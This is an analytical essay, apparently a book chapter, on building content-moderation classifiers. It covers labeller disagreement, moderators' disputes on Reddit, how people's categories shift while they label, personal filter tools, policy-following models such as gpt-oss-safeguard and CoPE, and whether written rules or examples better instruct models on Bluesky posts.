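Disputed labels limit how well any classifier can score. In the kappa example, a filter that copied labeller A exactly would have an F1 of 1 against A's labels and 0.67 against B's. Flagging all 40 items that either labeller flagged would give an F1 of 0.86 against each, which is the highest average any filter can reach.

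Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, estimated this ceiling for real datasets. They wanted to count each labeller's settled view as correct for that labeller, so they first had to remove slips. Suppose a person departs from a settled view with probability f. Two verdicts from that person on the same item then differ with probability

r = 2f(1 − f)

Repeated labels reveal r, and the equation gives f. In a large set of online comments from Jigsaw, a Google unit, people contradicted themselves 29% of the time on comments that between 55% and 60% of labellers had called toxic. That makes f about 0.18. If q is the observed share of "toxic" labels, the share p of people whose settled view is "toxic" follows from

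p = (q − f) / (1 − 2f)

For a comment with six "toxic" labels out of ten, p is about 0.65. Removing the slips makes the majority slightly larger, but about a third of people still disagree with it.

Gordon and colleagues then imagined a perfect classifier that always returned the majority's verdict. It would score 100% on an ordinary test with majority labels. Against individuals' settled views on the Jigsaw comments, its precision was 0.77 and its recall only 0.49. Its ROC AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen toxic comment scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, was 0.73, where guessing gives 0.5. An actual model from the time had a ROC AUC of 0.97 on the ordinary test and 0.73 against individuals' settled views. That matched the perfect classifier, so predicting the majority's verdict more accurately would have improved the model's score by almost nothing.

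The dataset closest to Stewart's problem consisted of web pages that people had rated for adult content. The perfect classifier matched 79.5% of people's settled views and 79.1% of the raw labels. People rarely made mistakes on this task, so nearly all the disagreement was between stable opinions. On the task of choosing the right sense of a word in a sentence, the perfect classifier scored 99.7%.

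These datasets are old, but a newer model would face the same ceiling on them because the labels cause it. The estimates are rough. Gordon and colleagues checked their method on 577 comments that some people had labelled at least three times, and it brought measured accuracy only 27% closer to the figure from the repeated labels. They also concede that someone who wavers over a comment might accept either verdict, which would make the adjusted score too harsh.

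The ceiling applies when one verdict per item has to satisfy many people. A company whose policy has an authoritative reading can score perfectly against that reading even if many users object to the results.

### Disagreement among moderators

Like hired labellers, moderators can disagree about what to remove, even though they know their communities and work under written rules. Gordon and colleagues cite a study of a popular Reddit forum whose moderators reached a kappa of only 0.46 and disagreed about 29% of removed posts.

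More recently, Alipour, Phadke and colleagues (2026), in *The Gray Area*, collected moderation logs of 4.3 million approvals and removals from 24 Reddit communities over the five years ending in November 2022. They called a case disputed if different moderators, human or automated, had taken opposite actions on it. Such cases accounted for 13.5% of all actions.

Much of this was software error. One bot removed a comment because "entrenched" contains "tren", which was on a list of banned terms about transgender topics. Another flagged a comment whose writer jokingly called himself a "europoor". The paper's figures for the bots' share are hard to reconcile. By one count, 87% of disputed sequences began with a bot and ended with a human, and by another, 54% of disputed cases involved only humans. Whatever the share, when a human restores a comment that a bot removed over a bad keyword match,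 the reversal doesn't show that people disagree about what the community should allow.

The 13.5% also doesn't measure how often two moderators would disagree if both judged the same comment. The log holds about 1.15 actions per comment, so most comments had only one, and nobody knows what a second moderator would have done. The communities had volunteered to publish their logs, and many were political or controversial.

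The subjects of the disputes fit the causes above. Trolling made up almost 10% of disputed cases and 5% of undisputed ones, and whether a comment is trolling depends on the writer's intent, which the text may not show. Moderators rarely disagreed about formatting rules. When one human moderator reversed another, the one who made the reversal had on average 51 days more experience. Alipour and colleagues interpret this as experts correcting beginners, but senior moderators may just feel freer to overrule people.

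Alipour and colleagues also asked six language models to approve or remove each comment in a sample, given the community's description and rules. They scored the models with macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two verdicts. The sample had equal numbers of approvals and removals, so guessing would score about 0.5. The best model scored 0.61 on cases that humans had decided without dispute and about 0.51 on cases where humans had contradicted each other. They conclude that better models may not be enough for the disputed cases.

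That may be right, but the experiment is weak evidence for it. The models saw each comment without the rest of the conversation, and a model that could read the whole thread might do much better on trolling. The best model did equally badly on undisputed cases that involved a bot, so something other than human disagreement was making cases hard. The experiment also counted the last moderator's action as the correct answer. If two moderators both understood a comment but wanted different things done with it, reading the thread would not help, and the model's score would depend on which of them had acted last.

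## How people turn an intuition into a classifier

A filter that serves only one person avoids disputes between moderators, because that person decides what it should remove. Its builder might show the person enough examples, record the verdicts and train a classifier on them. This assumes that the person already has a boundary for the examples to reveal. Stewart's sentence gives the same impression, since he did not suggest that seeing more films might change his mind.

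### Changing the category while labelling

*Structured Labeling for Facilitating Concept Evolution in Machine Learning* (Kulesza, Amershi and colleagues, 2014) uses "concept evolution" to mean changes in a person's idea of a category, such as spam, while they label examples of it. To find out how common this is, the researchers had nine machine learning experts label the same 200 pages twice, four weeks apart. On average, the experts gave 81.7% of the pages the same label both times (Amershi, *Better Machine Learning Through Data*, 2016), so a typical expert changed about 37 labels.

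Careless slips should go in both directions about equally often. For six of the nine experts, the changes were too lopsided for that, which suggests that their idea of the category had shifted. (With yes-or-no labels and 37 changes, a split of 25 to 12 would be statistically significant.) Gordon and colleagues' formula for removing slips would give these experts a slip rate of about 10%, although some of them had changed their minds.

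Kulesza and colleagues proposed having people sort items into named groups within "yes" and "no". Someone labelling pictures of cats might keep lions and cat posters in separate groups, and later move all the posters from "yes" to "no" at once. According to Amershi, people who worked this way revised their labels more often and labelled more consistently. The groups also show which questions the labeller had to settle. Complete written instructions would settle these questions in advance, but Chang, Amershi and Kamar (2017) note in *Revolt* that writing them is often prohibitively hard, even for seemingly simple categories.

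*Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), a study of people grading the output of language models, reports that participants needed criteria to grade outputs but had to grade outputs to work out their criteria. Some gave an output a bad grade only to stay consistent with their earlier grades, which makes labels look reliable even when they no longer match what the person thinks.

Some changes fit the idea that examples reveal a view the person already held. In *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026), a participant scoring medical cases by blood loss added the patient's age after noticing that blood loss is more serious in children. The participant would probably have agreed that age matters if asked beforehand. Wittgenstein's speaker, who did not mean gambling when he asked for a game, was in a similar position.

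Other changes may depend on what the person happened to see. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) asks how much people's criteria really change and how much people are just responding to the particular outputs they see. In the experiment in *'Concept creep' in perceptions of mental illness*, participants who saw fewer clear symptoms began to count milder ones as illness, though the effect was small. But *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* notes that people usually become more reluctant to say "yes" when targets are rare, and that the direction of the effect can depend on whether they get feedback after each answer. A tool that mostly shows people doubtful items could therefore move the boundary it is supposed to find. One way to check would be to show people the same items in different orders and mixtures and see whether their verdicts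 change.

### Three ways to build a personal filter

Wang, Yurechko and colleagues (2024), in *End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers*, compared three ways of turning a person's preferences into a filter. They recruited 37 people with no programming experience, mostly undergraduates, and asked them to imagine that their own YouTube videos about gun control had gone viral. Each participant marked 100 real comments "keep" or "remove", and these verdicts became the reference labels for that person's filters. The participants then spent 15 minutes with each of three systems, in random order:

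- Labelling: the participant marked more comments, and a small classifier learned from them.
- Rules: the participant listed phrases to remove, with combinations and exceptions, while the program suggested similar phrases and caught spelling variants.
- Prompting: the participant described unwanted comments in ordinary language, with examples if desired, and OpenAI's GPT-4 model applied the description.

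The researchers tested each filter every 30 seconds. The table gives the average differences between the systems and marks statistically significant ones with an asterisk.

| Comparison | Minutes | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting minus labelling | 5 | +0.131* | +0.190* | +0.159* |
| Prompting minus labelling | 15 | +0.074 | +0.205* | +0.141* |
| Prompting minus rules | 5 | +0.031 | +0.277* | +0.155* |
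| Prompting minus rules | 15 | −0.023 | +0.232* | +0.105* |
| Rules minus labelling | 5 | +0.100 | −0.087 | +0.005 |
| Rules minus labelling | 15 | +0.097* | −0.027 | +0.036 |

Prompting had the highest F1, almost entirely because of its higher recall. Accuracy hardly differed between the systems. The average participant wanted to remove 35 of the 100 comments, so a recall advantage of 0.205 means the prompted filter caught about seven more of those comments than the filter trained on labels. Because accuracy was about equal, it must also have removed about seven more comments that the participant wanted to keep. Whether that is an improvement depends on the user. One participant wanted to keep seeing "really crazy people" to avoid an echo chamber, while another thought losing a few good posts hardly mattered.

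With prompts, participants reached on average 95% of their best F1 within five minutes and 95% of their best recall within seven. The other two systems started lower and improved more slowly. Precision levelled off or fell with both prompts and rules, because participants found it harder to narrow the kinds of unwanted comment they had already described and tended to add new ones instead. One participant could not get the model to tell threats from comments that merely used words like "shoot". Another pasted an unwanted comment into the prompt, and the model still let it through.

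The reference labels may explain part of this plateau. Participants labelled the test comments before building their filters, so if their views later changed, a filter that followed the new views would score lower. In Amershi's example, a classifier that perfectly copied the experts' later judgments would have matched only 81.7% of their earlier labels, though four weeks had passed in that case.

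Participants found labelling examples easiest when they had an intuition they could not put into words, and they rated it less mentally demanding and less frustrating than writing prompts or rules. They found prompting easiest for clear, general preferences and rules easiest for specific topics, such as a recent bombing. When they ranked the systems for real use, there was no significant overall favourite.

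Labelling also frustrated participants. One wanted to remove calls for violence but could not find any to label. Another, who had no technical training, worried that if all the removed comments happened to mention Texas, the program would learn to remove comments about Texas. This is the problem of two rules that fit the same paradigm cases.

This experiment shows that people can apply a preference before they can state it, as Stewart said of himself. We cannot conclude from it that descriptions teach a classifier better than examples do, because GPT-4 received the descriptions while a much simpler program received the labels.

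### Finding borderline items

People have limited patience for labelling, so the choice of items matters. The labelling system used uncertainty sampling, which selects the items whose classification is least certain. These are the items with a predicted probability of "remove" closest to 0.5.

In *Agile Modeling*, Stretcu, Vendrow and colleagues (2023) used the same method for images. Fourteen volunteers each built a classifier for one category, such as "gourmet tuna" or "stop sign". A volunteer entered a few phrases, labelled 100 images that the program found using those phrases, and then labelled five more batches of 100 uncertain images. The process took 24 minutes on average. Volunteers could interpret their category as they liked. One counted only real stop signs in traffic, not drawings or posters.

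Crowd workers also labelled images for each category, using instructions in which the volunteers had noted difficult cases. On the harder categories, 600 labels from the volunteer produced a better classifier than 3,000 from the crowd. In *Modeling Collaborator*, Toubal, Avinash and colleagues (2024) then tried to replace most of the labelling with a language model. The model breaks the category into simple questions, such as whether the image contains tuna. A second model answers them from the image, and the first combines the answers into a label. The user labels only 100 images, to choose between versions of the system.

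Toubal and colleagues report the following average areas under the precision–recall curve, always measured against the user's own labels:

| Source of the training labels | Easy categories | Hard categories |
|---|---|---|
| User, about 600 images | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| Crowd, about 600 images | 0.72 | 0.57 |
| Crowd, about 3,000 images | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| Modeling Collaborator, about 3,000 images | 0.73 | 0.60 |

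More crowd labels helped with the easy categories but not with the hard ones, as one would expect if the crowd was labelling a slightly different category. The automatic system tied with the users on hard categories only because of one, "hand pointing", where it scored 0.81 and the user's labels scored 0.50. Without that category, the system averages 0.56 and the users 0.61.

A program can also ask users to label the items on which a model's predictions are inconsistent. *Promptimizer* (Wang, Yurechko and Zhang, 2025) does this with comments classified by a language model. When users later find mistakes, the program summarises what the mistakes have in common and suggests changes to the prompt. All 16 participants in a laboratory study preferred this to a fully automatic method of improving prompts, although the two methods produced filters that performed about equally well.

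### Agile Deliberation

In *Agile Deliberation* (2025), Wang, Stretcu and colleagues no longer assume that users know what they want at the start. They interviewed five professional content moderators and studied 20 definitions that moderators had written at work. The moderators usually began with a rough outline and then searched for images that tested it. For the category "beautiful images", for example, a picture of an industrial site turned into a park made them reconsider how to treat mixed scenes. The moderators found such images useful but slow to track down.

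The resulting system, from Google, works as follows:

1. The user names a category and describes it briefly. If it is a compound, a language model splits it into at most three parts. "Before and after achievements" becomes a before-and-after layout and an achievement.
2. For each part, the model suggests sub-concepts that may belong or not. For "healthy food", these include fresh fruit and fried fast food. The user looks at sample images and decides which sub-concepts to include, exclude or ignore, which produces a first written definition.
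3. The model writes searches for doubtful cases, such as salads with heavy mayonnaise dressings. The program retrieves 50 to 100 images for each search, removes near-duplicates and groups the rest by appearance.
4. The program chooses a group with the highest value of u + β√(log t / n). Here u is how useful the group has been so far, t is the round, n is how often the user has seen the group, and β sets how strongly the program favours groups it has rarely shown. A model describes in a sentence what is doubtful about each image, and the program picks several images with similar descriptions, so that each batch raises one issue.
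5. The user decides whether each image belongs and sees the model's verdict and reasons. If they disagree, the user gives a short reason, such as "too much cream in this salad".
6. The model drafts several revised definitions. The program tests each on all the images labelled so far and keeps the one with the highest F1. The user can edit it before the next round.

The program looks for images that are borderline in meaning because a model's score can be a poor guide to what people find doubtful. Wang and colleagues point out that models that interpret images and text often give high-confidence scores to cases that puzzle people and low-confidence scores to cases that people find easy. The earlier medical image shows how this can happen. With one choice of weights, the stored-example formula gave it a probability of more than 0.99 for "block". Uncertainty sampling would not have selected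 the image, although it was the one the company needed to discuss. A batch of images that share a described ambiguity also gives the user a question to answer, such as how much dressing a healthy salad can have.

When choosing a definition, step 6 treats the user's first and latest labels as equally correct, which is a weakness if the user's views change. Someone who has changed their mind about creamy salads needs to correct their old labels, or those labels will count against a definition that reflects the new view.

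### Eighteen sessions

Nine people without professional moderation experience each took part in two sessions of about 90 minutes. They used Agile Deliberation to define one category, and for the other they searched for images and edited the definition by hand. The categories were "healthy food" and "paid to play", meaning clickbait images that promise unrealistic rewards for online entertainment. Participants worked on a definition for about 45 minutes and then labelled 200 new images to test it.

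Two automatic baselines used no feedback from the user. The zero-shot baseline applied the short initial description directly, and Modeling Collaborator expanded it first. The table shows average F1 scores.

| Category and participants' method | Zero-shot | Modeling Collaborator | Participants' definitions | Gain over zero-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid to play, Agile Deliberation | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.59 | +0.11 |
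| Paid to play, manual | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.51 | +0.08 |
| Healthy food, Agile Deliberation | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.58 | +0.10 |
| Healthy food, manual | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.79 | −0.03 |

Agile Deliberation beat the zero-shot baseline by about 0.105 on average and Modeling Collaborator by about 0.07. Its advantage over manual work is less certain. For "paid to play", the gap was 0.03, and each group had only a handful of people. For "healthy food", the gap was larger, but the manual group started at 0.82, which left little room to improve.

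If the model began with the same description for everyone, it flagged the same test images in both groups at the start. Yet participants in the manual group accepted 73% of the flagged images as healthy food, and those in the other group only 33%. The two groups may have had different views on food. But they labelled the test images after their sessions, so an hour of looking at doubtful meals may also have made one group stricter. There was no such gap for "paid to play", which makes the first explanation somewhat more likely.

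All nine participants preferred Agile Deliberation and reported less effort and stress with it. In the manual sessions, they often kept searching for one kind of borderline image, such as healthy food served with something fried. One participant explained, "sometimes I don't know what is the borderline for my definitions."

The study did not test the parts of the system separately, so it does not show that searching by meaning works better than uncertainty sampling. Wang and colleagues also tested the finished definitions on two Qwen models. The Agile Deliberation definitions still improved on the zero-shot scores by 0.05 to 0.10. For "paid to play", however, the manual definitions raised the scores more on both models, by 0.15 and 0.12 compared with 0.06 and 0.10.

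### Faithful to one person

Both the YouTube study and the Agile Deliberation study score each filter against labels from the person who built it. A high score therefore shows that the filter matches that person's judgment, but not whether other people would agree. This is the right test for a personal filter, since nobody else has to accept the results, but a platform that wants to apply the filter to everyone needs more evidence.

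The YouTube study gives some idea of how much the filters would differ. On half of the comments, at most 75% of participants agreed on a verdict, so two people picked at random would disagree about such a comment at least 37.5% of the time (2 × 0.75 × 0.25). Perfect filters for those two people would, on average, disagree on at least 18.75% of all comments, even though each would have an F1 of 1 when measured against its own user's verdicts.

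Stretcu and colleagues' experiment came closer to testing whether a second person can take over someone's category. Crowd workers had the volunteer's written instructions but still produced worse labels for the hard categories. However, the volunteers were not professional policy writers, and Röttger and colleagues' detailed guidelines led to much better agreement, so better instructions might work.

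### Turning Stewart's sentence into labels

To produce labels that other people could use, Stewart would have had to do something like this:

1. Watch a random sample of the films in question as well as some obvious cases, and record a verdict and a short reason for each.
2. Sort the films into named groups and draft a description from them. The list he borrowed for his *Ginzburg* dissent could have been a first draft.
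3. Look for films that the draft leaves in doubt. He could search by meaning, add films on which a model contradicts itself, and include some random ones in case both methods miss something.
4. Revise the draft, then reconsider the earlier verdicts that conflict with it. *Provenance Guided Incremental Learning Under Evolving Concept Definitions* (2026) suggests relabelling items automatically where the new definition settles the answer, and sending only the ambiguous ones to a person.
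5. Judge some of the films again a few weeks later without looking at the old verdicts. If many verdicts change, or most of the changes go in one direction, the category is still moving and he should return to step 3.
6. Give the description and the examples to people who have never discussed the subject with him. They and Stewart should then label a new random sample separately.

If he skipped the last step, only he would have reason to trust a filter built from his labels. His own consistency in step 5 is a reasonable target for the other labellers. If they matched his verdicts about as often as he matched his own, an engineer could use their labels in place of his. If they fell well short, he could look at the films they disagreed about and try to explain his verdicts better, or accept that the category was partly a matter of his taste.

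## Written rules or examples as instructions to a model

In the last step of that procedure, people who had never spoken to Stewart would read his description before they labelled a film. Most classifiers learn one fixed list of harms from labels alone, without a description. As OpenAI explains, such a classifier has to infer the policy from what the flagged items have in common and how they differ from the rest. If a company later decides to allow medical images, it has to relabel the affected items and train the classifier again.

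OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025, takes a written policy as input along with each item it classifies. It grew out of an internal tool called Safety Reasoner, which OpenAI trained by giving it policies to apply and rewarding it when its verdicts matched those of human experts. Safety Reasoner still learned from labelled examples, but it learned how to apply a given policy, whereas older classifiers learn the boundary of a single policy.

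This takes time and computing power. For biology and self-harm, OpenAI first runs small, fast classifiers to find content on those subjects, and Safety Reasoner reviews only that content. In some launches, safety reasoning has used as much as 16% of total compute. OpenAI also concedes that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still beat gpt-oss-safeguard. Those labels may reflect distinctions that nobody wrote into the policy, or the older kind of classifier may be better at copying the labellers' habits.

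### Training on policies that contradict each other

A model that has already learned what people usually call hate speech can do well on an ordinary hate speech policy without using the policy's text. In *CoPE*, Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025) trained a small model in a way that makes this shortcut fail.

Each of their policies defines the harm, lists violations and exceptions, and gives some borderline examples. For each of seven harms, including sexual content and harassment, they wrote a moderate policy and four variants that range from very permissive to very strict. For some harms, they then made three to five variants of each policy with smaller changes, such as dropping one group from a list of protected groups, which produced 15 to 25 policies per harm.

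Each training example consists of a policy, an item and a label. The same passage from a sex education leaflet could appear twice, once with a policy that forbids any description of sex and once with a policy that exempts teaching material. The labels would differ, so the model could get both right only by using the policy.

The method needs policies that leave little room for interpretation. To find unclear wording, the team did the following:

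1. They wrote a policy and had a language model rewrite it in different words with the same meaning.
2. An automatic labelling tool built on GPT-4 labelled the same items under each version.
3. The team looked only at the items whose two labels differed, and chose the label that fitted the original text better.
4. They revised the policy and repeated the process until the two sets of labels matched with an F1 above 0.9.

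Mismatches are an easy way to find bad drafting. Matches are weaker evidence because the same tool produced both labels. If it misreads both versions in the same way, the labels match and nobody checks the item. Chakrabarti and colleagues describe 0.9 as a level of agreement among human readers, but the procedure compares two sets of automatic labels.

The resulting model, CoPE, has 9 billion parameters. The team tested it on policies and items that they had held back from training, with these F1 scores:

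| Harm | CoPE | GPT-4o | Llama Guard 3 (fixed list of harms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| Toxic speech | 0.90 | 0.75 | not reported |
| Sexual content | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.60 |
| Self-harm | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| Harassment | 0.73 | 0.30 | not reported |

GPT-4o was already an old model by then, and the same people wrote the test and training policies in the same format. On Ethos, a hate speech dataset made by other researchers, CoPE and GPT-4o both scored 0.84.

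The team avoided criteria that require subjective interpretation, such as inferring what an author intended, and accept that very subjective categories may never reach the 0.9 threshold. This excludes much of what troubled the courts. Stewart's borrowed description depends on whether a film has any pretence of artistic value, and the *Miller* test on whether a work has serious value. A policy containing either phrase would probably fail at step 4.

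### A published rulebook

Developers also write rules for what their models may produce. OpenAI publishes its rules in the Model Spec, which OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. According to the blogger thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the February 2025 version prohibited sexual content involving minors, even if the user supplied the text and only wanted it translated or otherwise transformed. It treated erotica as sensitive content, which the model could write in appropriate contexts.

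The word "appropriate" leaves most of the second rule open to interpretation, and worked examples are an obvious way to clarify it. The Spec contains many, but *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* criticises them for often being "most convenient world" examples, where the circumstances make the right answer easy. If so, they mostly repeat what the rules already make clear. An example close to the line, like the earlier medical image, would give the model more guidance.

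### Rules against examples on Bluesky

CoPE's policies and the Model Spec mix rules with examples, so neither shows which of the two instructs a model better. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* compares them directly on ModerationBench, a set of 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky:

| Subset (1,000 posts each) | How the researchers chose the posts | Violating, according to the human labels |
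|---|---|---|
| Random | At random from all posts | 2.7% |
| Moderated | From posts that Bluesky had labelled, balanced across nine labels such as "porn", "nudity" and "rude" | 83.7% |
| Near-moderated | Unlabelled posts that most resembled the moderated ones | 34.6% |
| Safe | From verified organisations such as news media and universities | 0% |

Two of the researchers labelled every post, and a third settled their disagreements. The first two reached a kappa of 0.81.

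For the rule-based tests, the researchers gave models up to three kinds of text: short definitions of the labels (242 words in total), the reasons for the policy from Bluesky's community guidelines (1,574 words), and detailed rules (1,198 words). They tested the definitions alone, with the reasons, with the detailed rules, and with both. Bluesky doesn't publish the rules its human moderators use, so the language model Claude Sonnet drafted most of the detailed rules from the documentation of Hive, the commercial image classifier that Bluesky relies on.

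With only the definitions, the models flagged far more random posts than the human labellers did. The detailed rules roughly halved the flagging rates and raised F1 by up to 25%, while the reasons helped less. Detail matters for a label like "rude", whose short definition covers crude language in general, while the detailed version exempts swearing about a situation or an object.

For the example-based tests, the models saw the short definitions plus ten past posts for each label and ten safe posts. The researchers chose these posts at random, by how typical they were of their label, or by how similar they were to the post under review. Typical examples worked best for most models. The table compares typical examples with the full set of rules on the random posts.

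| Model | Instructions | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Full rules | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Typical examples | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Full rules | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.41 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Typical examples | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 4 (open weights) | Full rules | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| Gemma 4 (open weights) | Typical examples | 0.31 | 0.92 | 0.47 |
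| Bluesky's own system | | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.22 |

The recall figures are all consistent with a total of 24 violating posts. If that is the total, Gemini caught 16 with either the rules or the examples, and it wrongly flagged 13 harmless posts with the rules and 14 with the examples. The gap between its scores of 0.60 and 0.59 then comes from one harmless post, and even a much larger gap could have been luck. The near-moderated posts are better evidence for a tie, because about 346 of them are violating. On those posts, Gemini scored 0.83 with rules and 0.84 with examples, and Gemma scored 0.81 and 0.82.

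Most of the other open models did worse with examples. Qwen3.5, for instance, flagged 22% of random posts when given typical examples, compared with about 3% under the full rules. The test was a little unfair to examples, because it gave each open model three chances to flag a harmless post. The examples didn't all fit into one prompt for these models, so the researchers asked separately about sexual, graphic and hostile content and flagged a post if any answer was positive.

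### Why the most similar examples did badly

The most similar past decisions worked worst as examples, even though the stored-example theory of human classification relies on close matches. On average, the ten models flagged 14% of harmless random posts when given typical examples, 17% with random ones and 29% with the most similar ones. Wrong "rude" verdicts more than doubled, from 523 to 1,247.

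The researchers suspect that the models matched superficial words and images. The choice of examples probably made this worse. For a harmless post containing a swear word, the program looked up the ten closest posts under each of nine violating labels, and many of those would have contained similar swearing. The ten safe examples came from verified organisations, which seldom swear. The examples therefore included many similar posts that Bluesky had labelled and hardly any that it had rightly left alone. A store that included permitted swearing might have worked much better, so this result isn't evidence against large libraries of past cases in general.

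The examples also had faulty labels. They came from Bluesky's past decisions, and the human labellers judged 16% of the moderated posts to be harmless. If the examples were no better, the researchers would have rejected the labels on about 15 of the 90 violating posts in a prompt. Typical examples may contain fewer such mistakes, which could be another reason they worked best. The scoring also favoured rules, because the researchers had labelled the posts using Bluesky's written definitions and their own codebook. It is impressive that examples came so close despite these handicaps.

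Examples were more expensive than rules, though. Labelling all 4,000 posts with Gemini cost $41 using the full rules, $113 using typical examples and $494 using the most similar ones. With GPT-5.6, the full rules cost $63 and typical examples $2,001. Gemma was about 6.5 times slower with typical examples. Google's safety filter also blocked requests for up to 11.4% of the moderated posts when the prompt contained examples, compared with at most 0.7% when it contained rules.

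### Models tuned for safety

Meta had tuned Llama Guard 4 to detect a fixed list of harms in conversations with AI models. Using that list, it had an F1 of 0.14 on the random posts and flagged 15% of the posts from verified organisations, none of which were violations. With Bluesky's policy, its F1 rose to 0.24, still well below the 0.44 of Llama 4, the general model it was based on.

The researchers conclude that tuning on a fixed list made the model hard to redirect, and they may be right. But Shieldstral, which was trained to accept any policy, scored only 0.13 and flagged 34% of the random posts. It has only 3 billion parameters, and it answered ten questions about each post, which gave it even more chances to flag a post wrongly than the open models had in the example tests. CoPE's results suggest that a small model can learn to follow policies, at least if they are written in the format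 it was trained on.

### When two models read the same rules differently

Gemma and Qwen usually gave the moderated posts the same label. When they disagreed, they tended to cite different parts of the policy. One post called punching Nazis as American as baseball and apple pie. Gemma labelled it a threat, citing the ban on promoting violence, while Qwen labelled it safe, citing the allowance for provocative political commentary. The policy does not specify which passage takes precedence.

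Two of the researchers then judged which model had made the better decision in each dispute. Their agreement was low, with a kappa of only 0.27, compared with 0.81 for the labels overall. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the judges could also choose "both" or "neither", which gave them more ways to disagree. Still, the gap is what one would expect if most posts are easy to label and the disputed ones are among the few hard ones. When one model had labeled a post "rude" and the other "safe", the judges agreed on the better decision in only 40% of cases.

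Models may also leave much of a long policy unused. The researchers divided their policy into 177 rules and asked both models to quote the rules behind each decision. Forty percent of the rules never appeared in either model's quotes.

### Unfamiliar, interacting and changed rules

Bluesky's rules resemble those of other platforms, so a model could often guess them. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) makes guessing harder by pairing each of 1,000 conversations with three policies. The first policy's rules are independent. The second adds exceptions and conditions that change how other rules apply, and the third expresses a similar structure in an invented framework with made-up concepts. A model has to name exactly the rules that a conversation breaks, usually about six. The table shows how often models got the whole set right.

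| Model and method | Independent rules (16 on average) | Interacting rules (29) | Invented framework (33) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, whole policy at once | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, whole policy at once | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |

These scores understate how well the models judge individual rules. A model that judged each rule correctly 96% of the time, with independent errors, would get all 16 rules right in 52% of cases and all 29 in 31%. The larger number of rules is therefore enough to explain GPT-5.5's drop from the first column to the second. With 33 rules, the hypothetical model would still score 26%, so the invented frameworks seem to have been harder for GPT-5.5.

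The extra rules alone would have lowered gpt-oss-safeguard's score in the second column to roughly 17%, but it scored 2%. It did far better when the researchers picked out the text relevant to each rule and asked about one rule at a time, so its difficulty was evidently in putting the rules together. A common mistake with exceptions was to apply one because a phrase in the conversation resembled its condition, even though other details ruled it out. Language models wrote the conversations, policies and labels, and experts checked only a sample, so some of the apparent errors may be due to wrong labels.

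In *RuleSafe-VL*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested similar skills on 2,166 pairs of images and text about nudity, dangerous behaviour and injuries. The best model scored 69 out of 100 at finding the rules that apply and 65 at working out how rules affect one another. Human experts scored 91 and 87. In another test, the models judged the same pair for different audiences and purposes, such as children or medical use. The best model judged every version correctly in only 35% of cases, compared with 84% for the experts. A model shared by the drawing app and the surgeons' library would need this skill. Models were also poor at recognising when they lacked the information to decide. Spelling out the relevant rules changed their scores on that task by between −3.8 and +5.5 points.

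A policy may also permit content that a model has learned to avoid. In *GMP*, Dong, She and colleagues (2026) judged 2,000 texts under four sets of rules. The rules for shopping reviews forbid all insults, while those for an esports chat forbid only certain kinds, such as insults about gender. GPT-4.1 had a precision of 0.72 under the shopping rules and 0.51 under the esports rules. Dong and colleagues suggest that models react to offensive words even when the rules allow them.

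This is plausible, but the drop in precision is weak evidence for it. General insults were the most common violation in the data, so many more texts break the shopping rules than the esports rules, and precision falls when violations are rarer. A filter that catches 80% of violations and wrongly flags 20% of permitted texts has a precision of 0.80 if half of the texts are violations, but 0.50 if a fifth are. Adding two worked examples to the prompt raised F1 by an average of 0.03 across the four sets of rules, and by 0.07 for the rules of a coding forum.

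### What rules and examples each contribute

Written rules have advantages that these scores don't measure. Users can read the rules before they post and dispute how a filter applied them, which gives users the kind of fair warning that *Miller* aimed for. Rules are also easy to revise. One line in Bluesky's definitions covers a clinical photograph by labeling nudity without sexual intent "nudity" and not "porn". But the warning is less useful if the model applies a different rule from the one a user would expect, and the tests on interacting rules suggest that this happens often.

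The argument for using examples is that they can convey what the rules leave out. With typical examples, Gemma caught 22 violations among the random posts, up from 16, but its false positives also rose, from about 22 to 48. The researchers examined 27 moderated posts that Gemma had passed under the rules but flagged after seeing examples. In 22 cases, the human labels agreed with the decision Gemma had made under the rules. The other five were real violations that the examples had helped Gemma catch, including a political post full of slurs.

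Both kinds of prompt mixed rules with examples. The example prompts included the label definitions, and the detailed rules contain many illustrations, such as underwear visible above low-worn trousers. The researchers never combined the detailed rules with past posts, because the prompts would have been too long. Developers would most want to see that combination tested, with borderline posts as the examples.

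An example might help a model classify a post about punching Nazis, which could fall under both a policy's ban on promoting violence and its allowance for political commentary. A developer could add a rule that the ban overrides the allowance, but that rule would also decide many posts that nobody has looked at. Adding the post itself to the policy, with a verdict and a short reason, would decide fewer other posts and carry less risk of blocking something the developer wanted to keep.

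## Deciding by precedent

A post stored with a verdict and a short reason is close to what lawyers call a precedent, a past case that later judges may treat as an example or as a rule. Suppose the company with the medical image at (8, 8) allows it. The verdict alone shows only that one item with those scores passed. If the company also records a reason, perhaps that surgeons need such images for teaching, a later moderator can see that the precedent does not cover an equally explicit art film. If the same image turns up in an advertisement, the moderator can "distinguish" the precedent by pointing to a difference that makes its reason irrelevant. The company can also overrule the precedent, after which it no longer counts.

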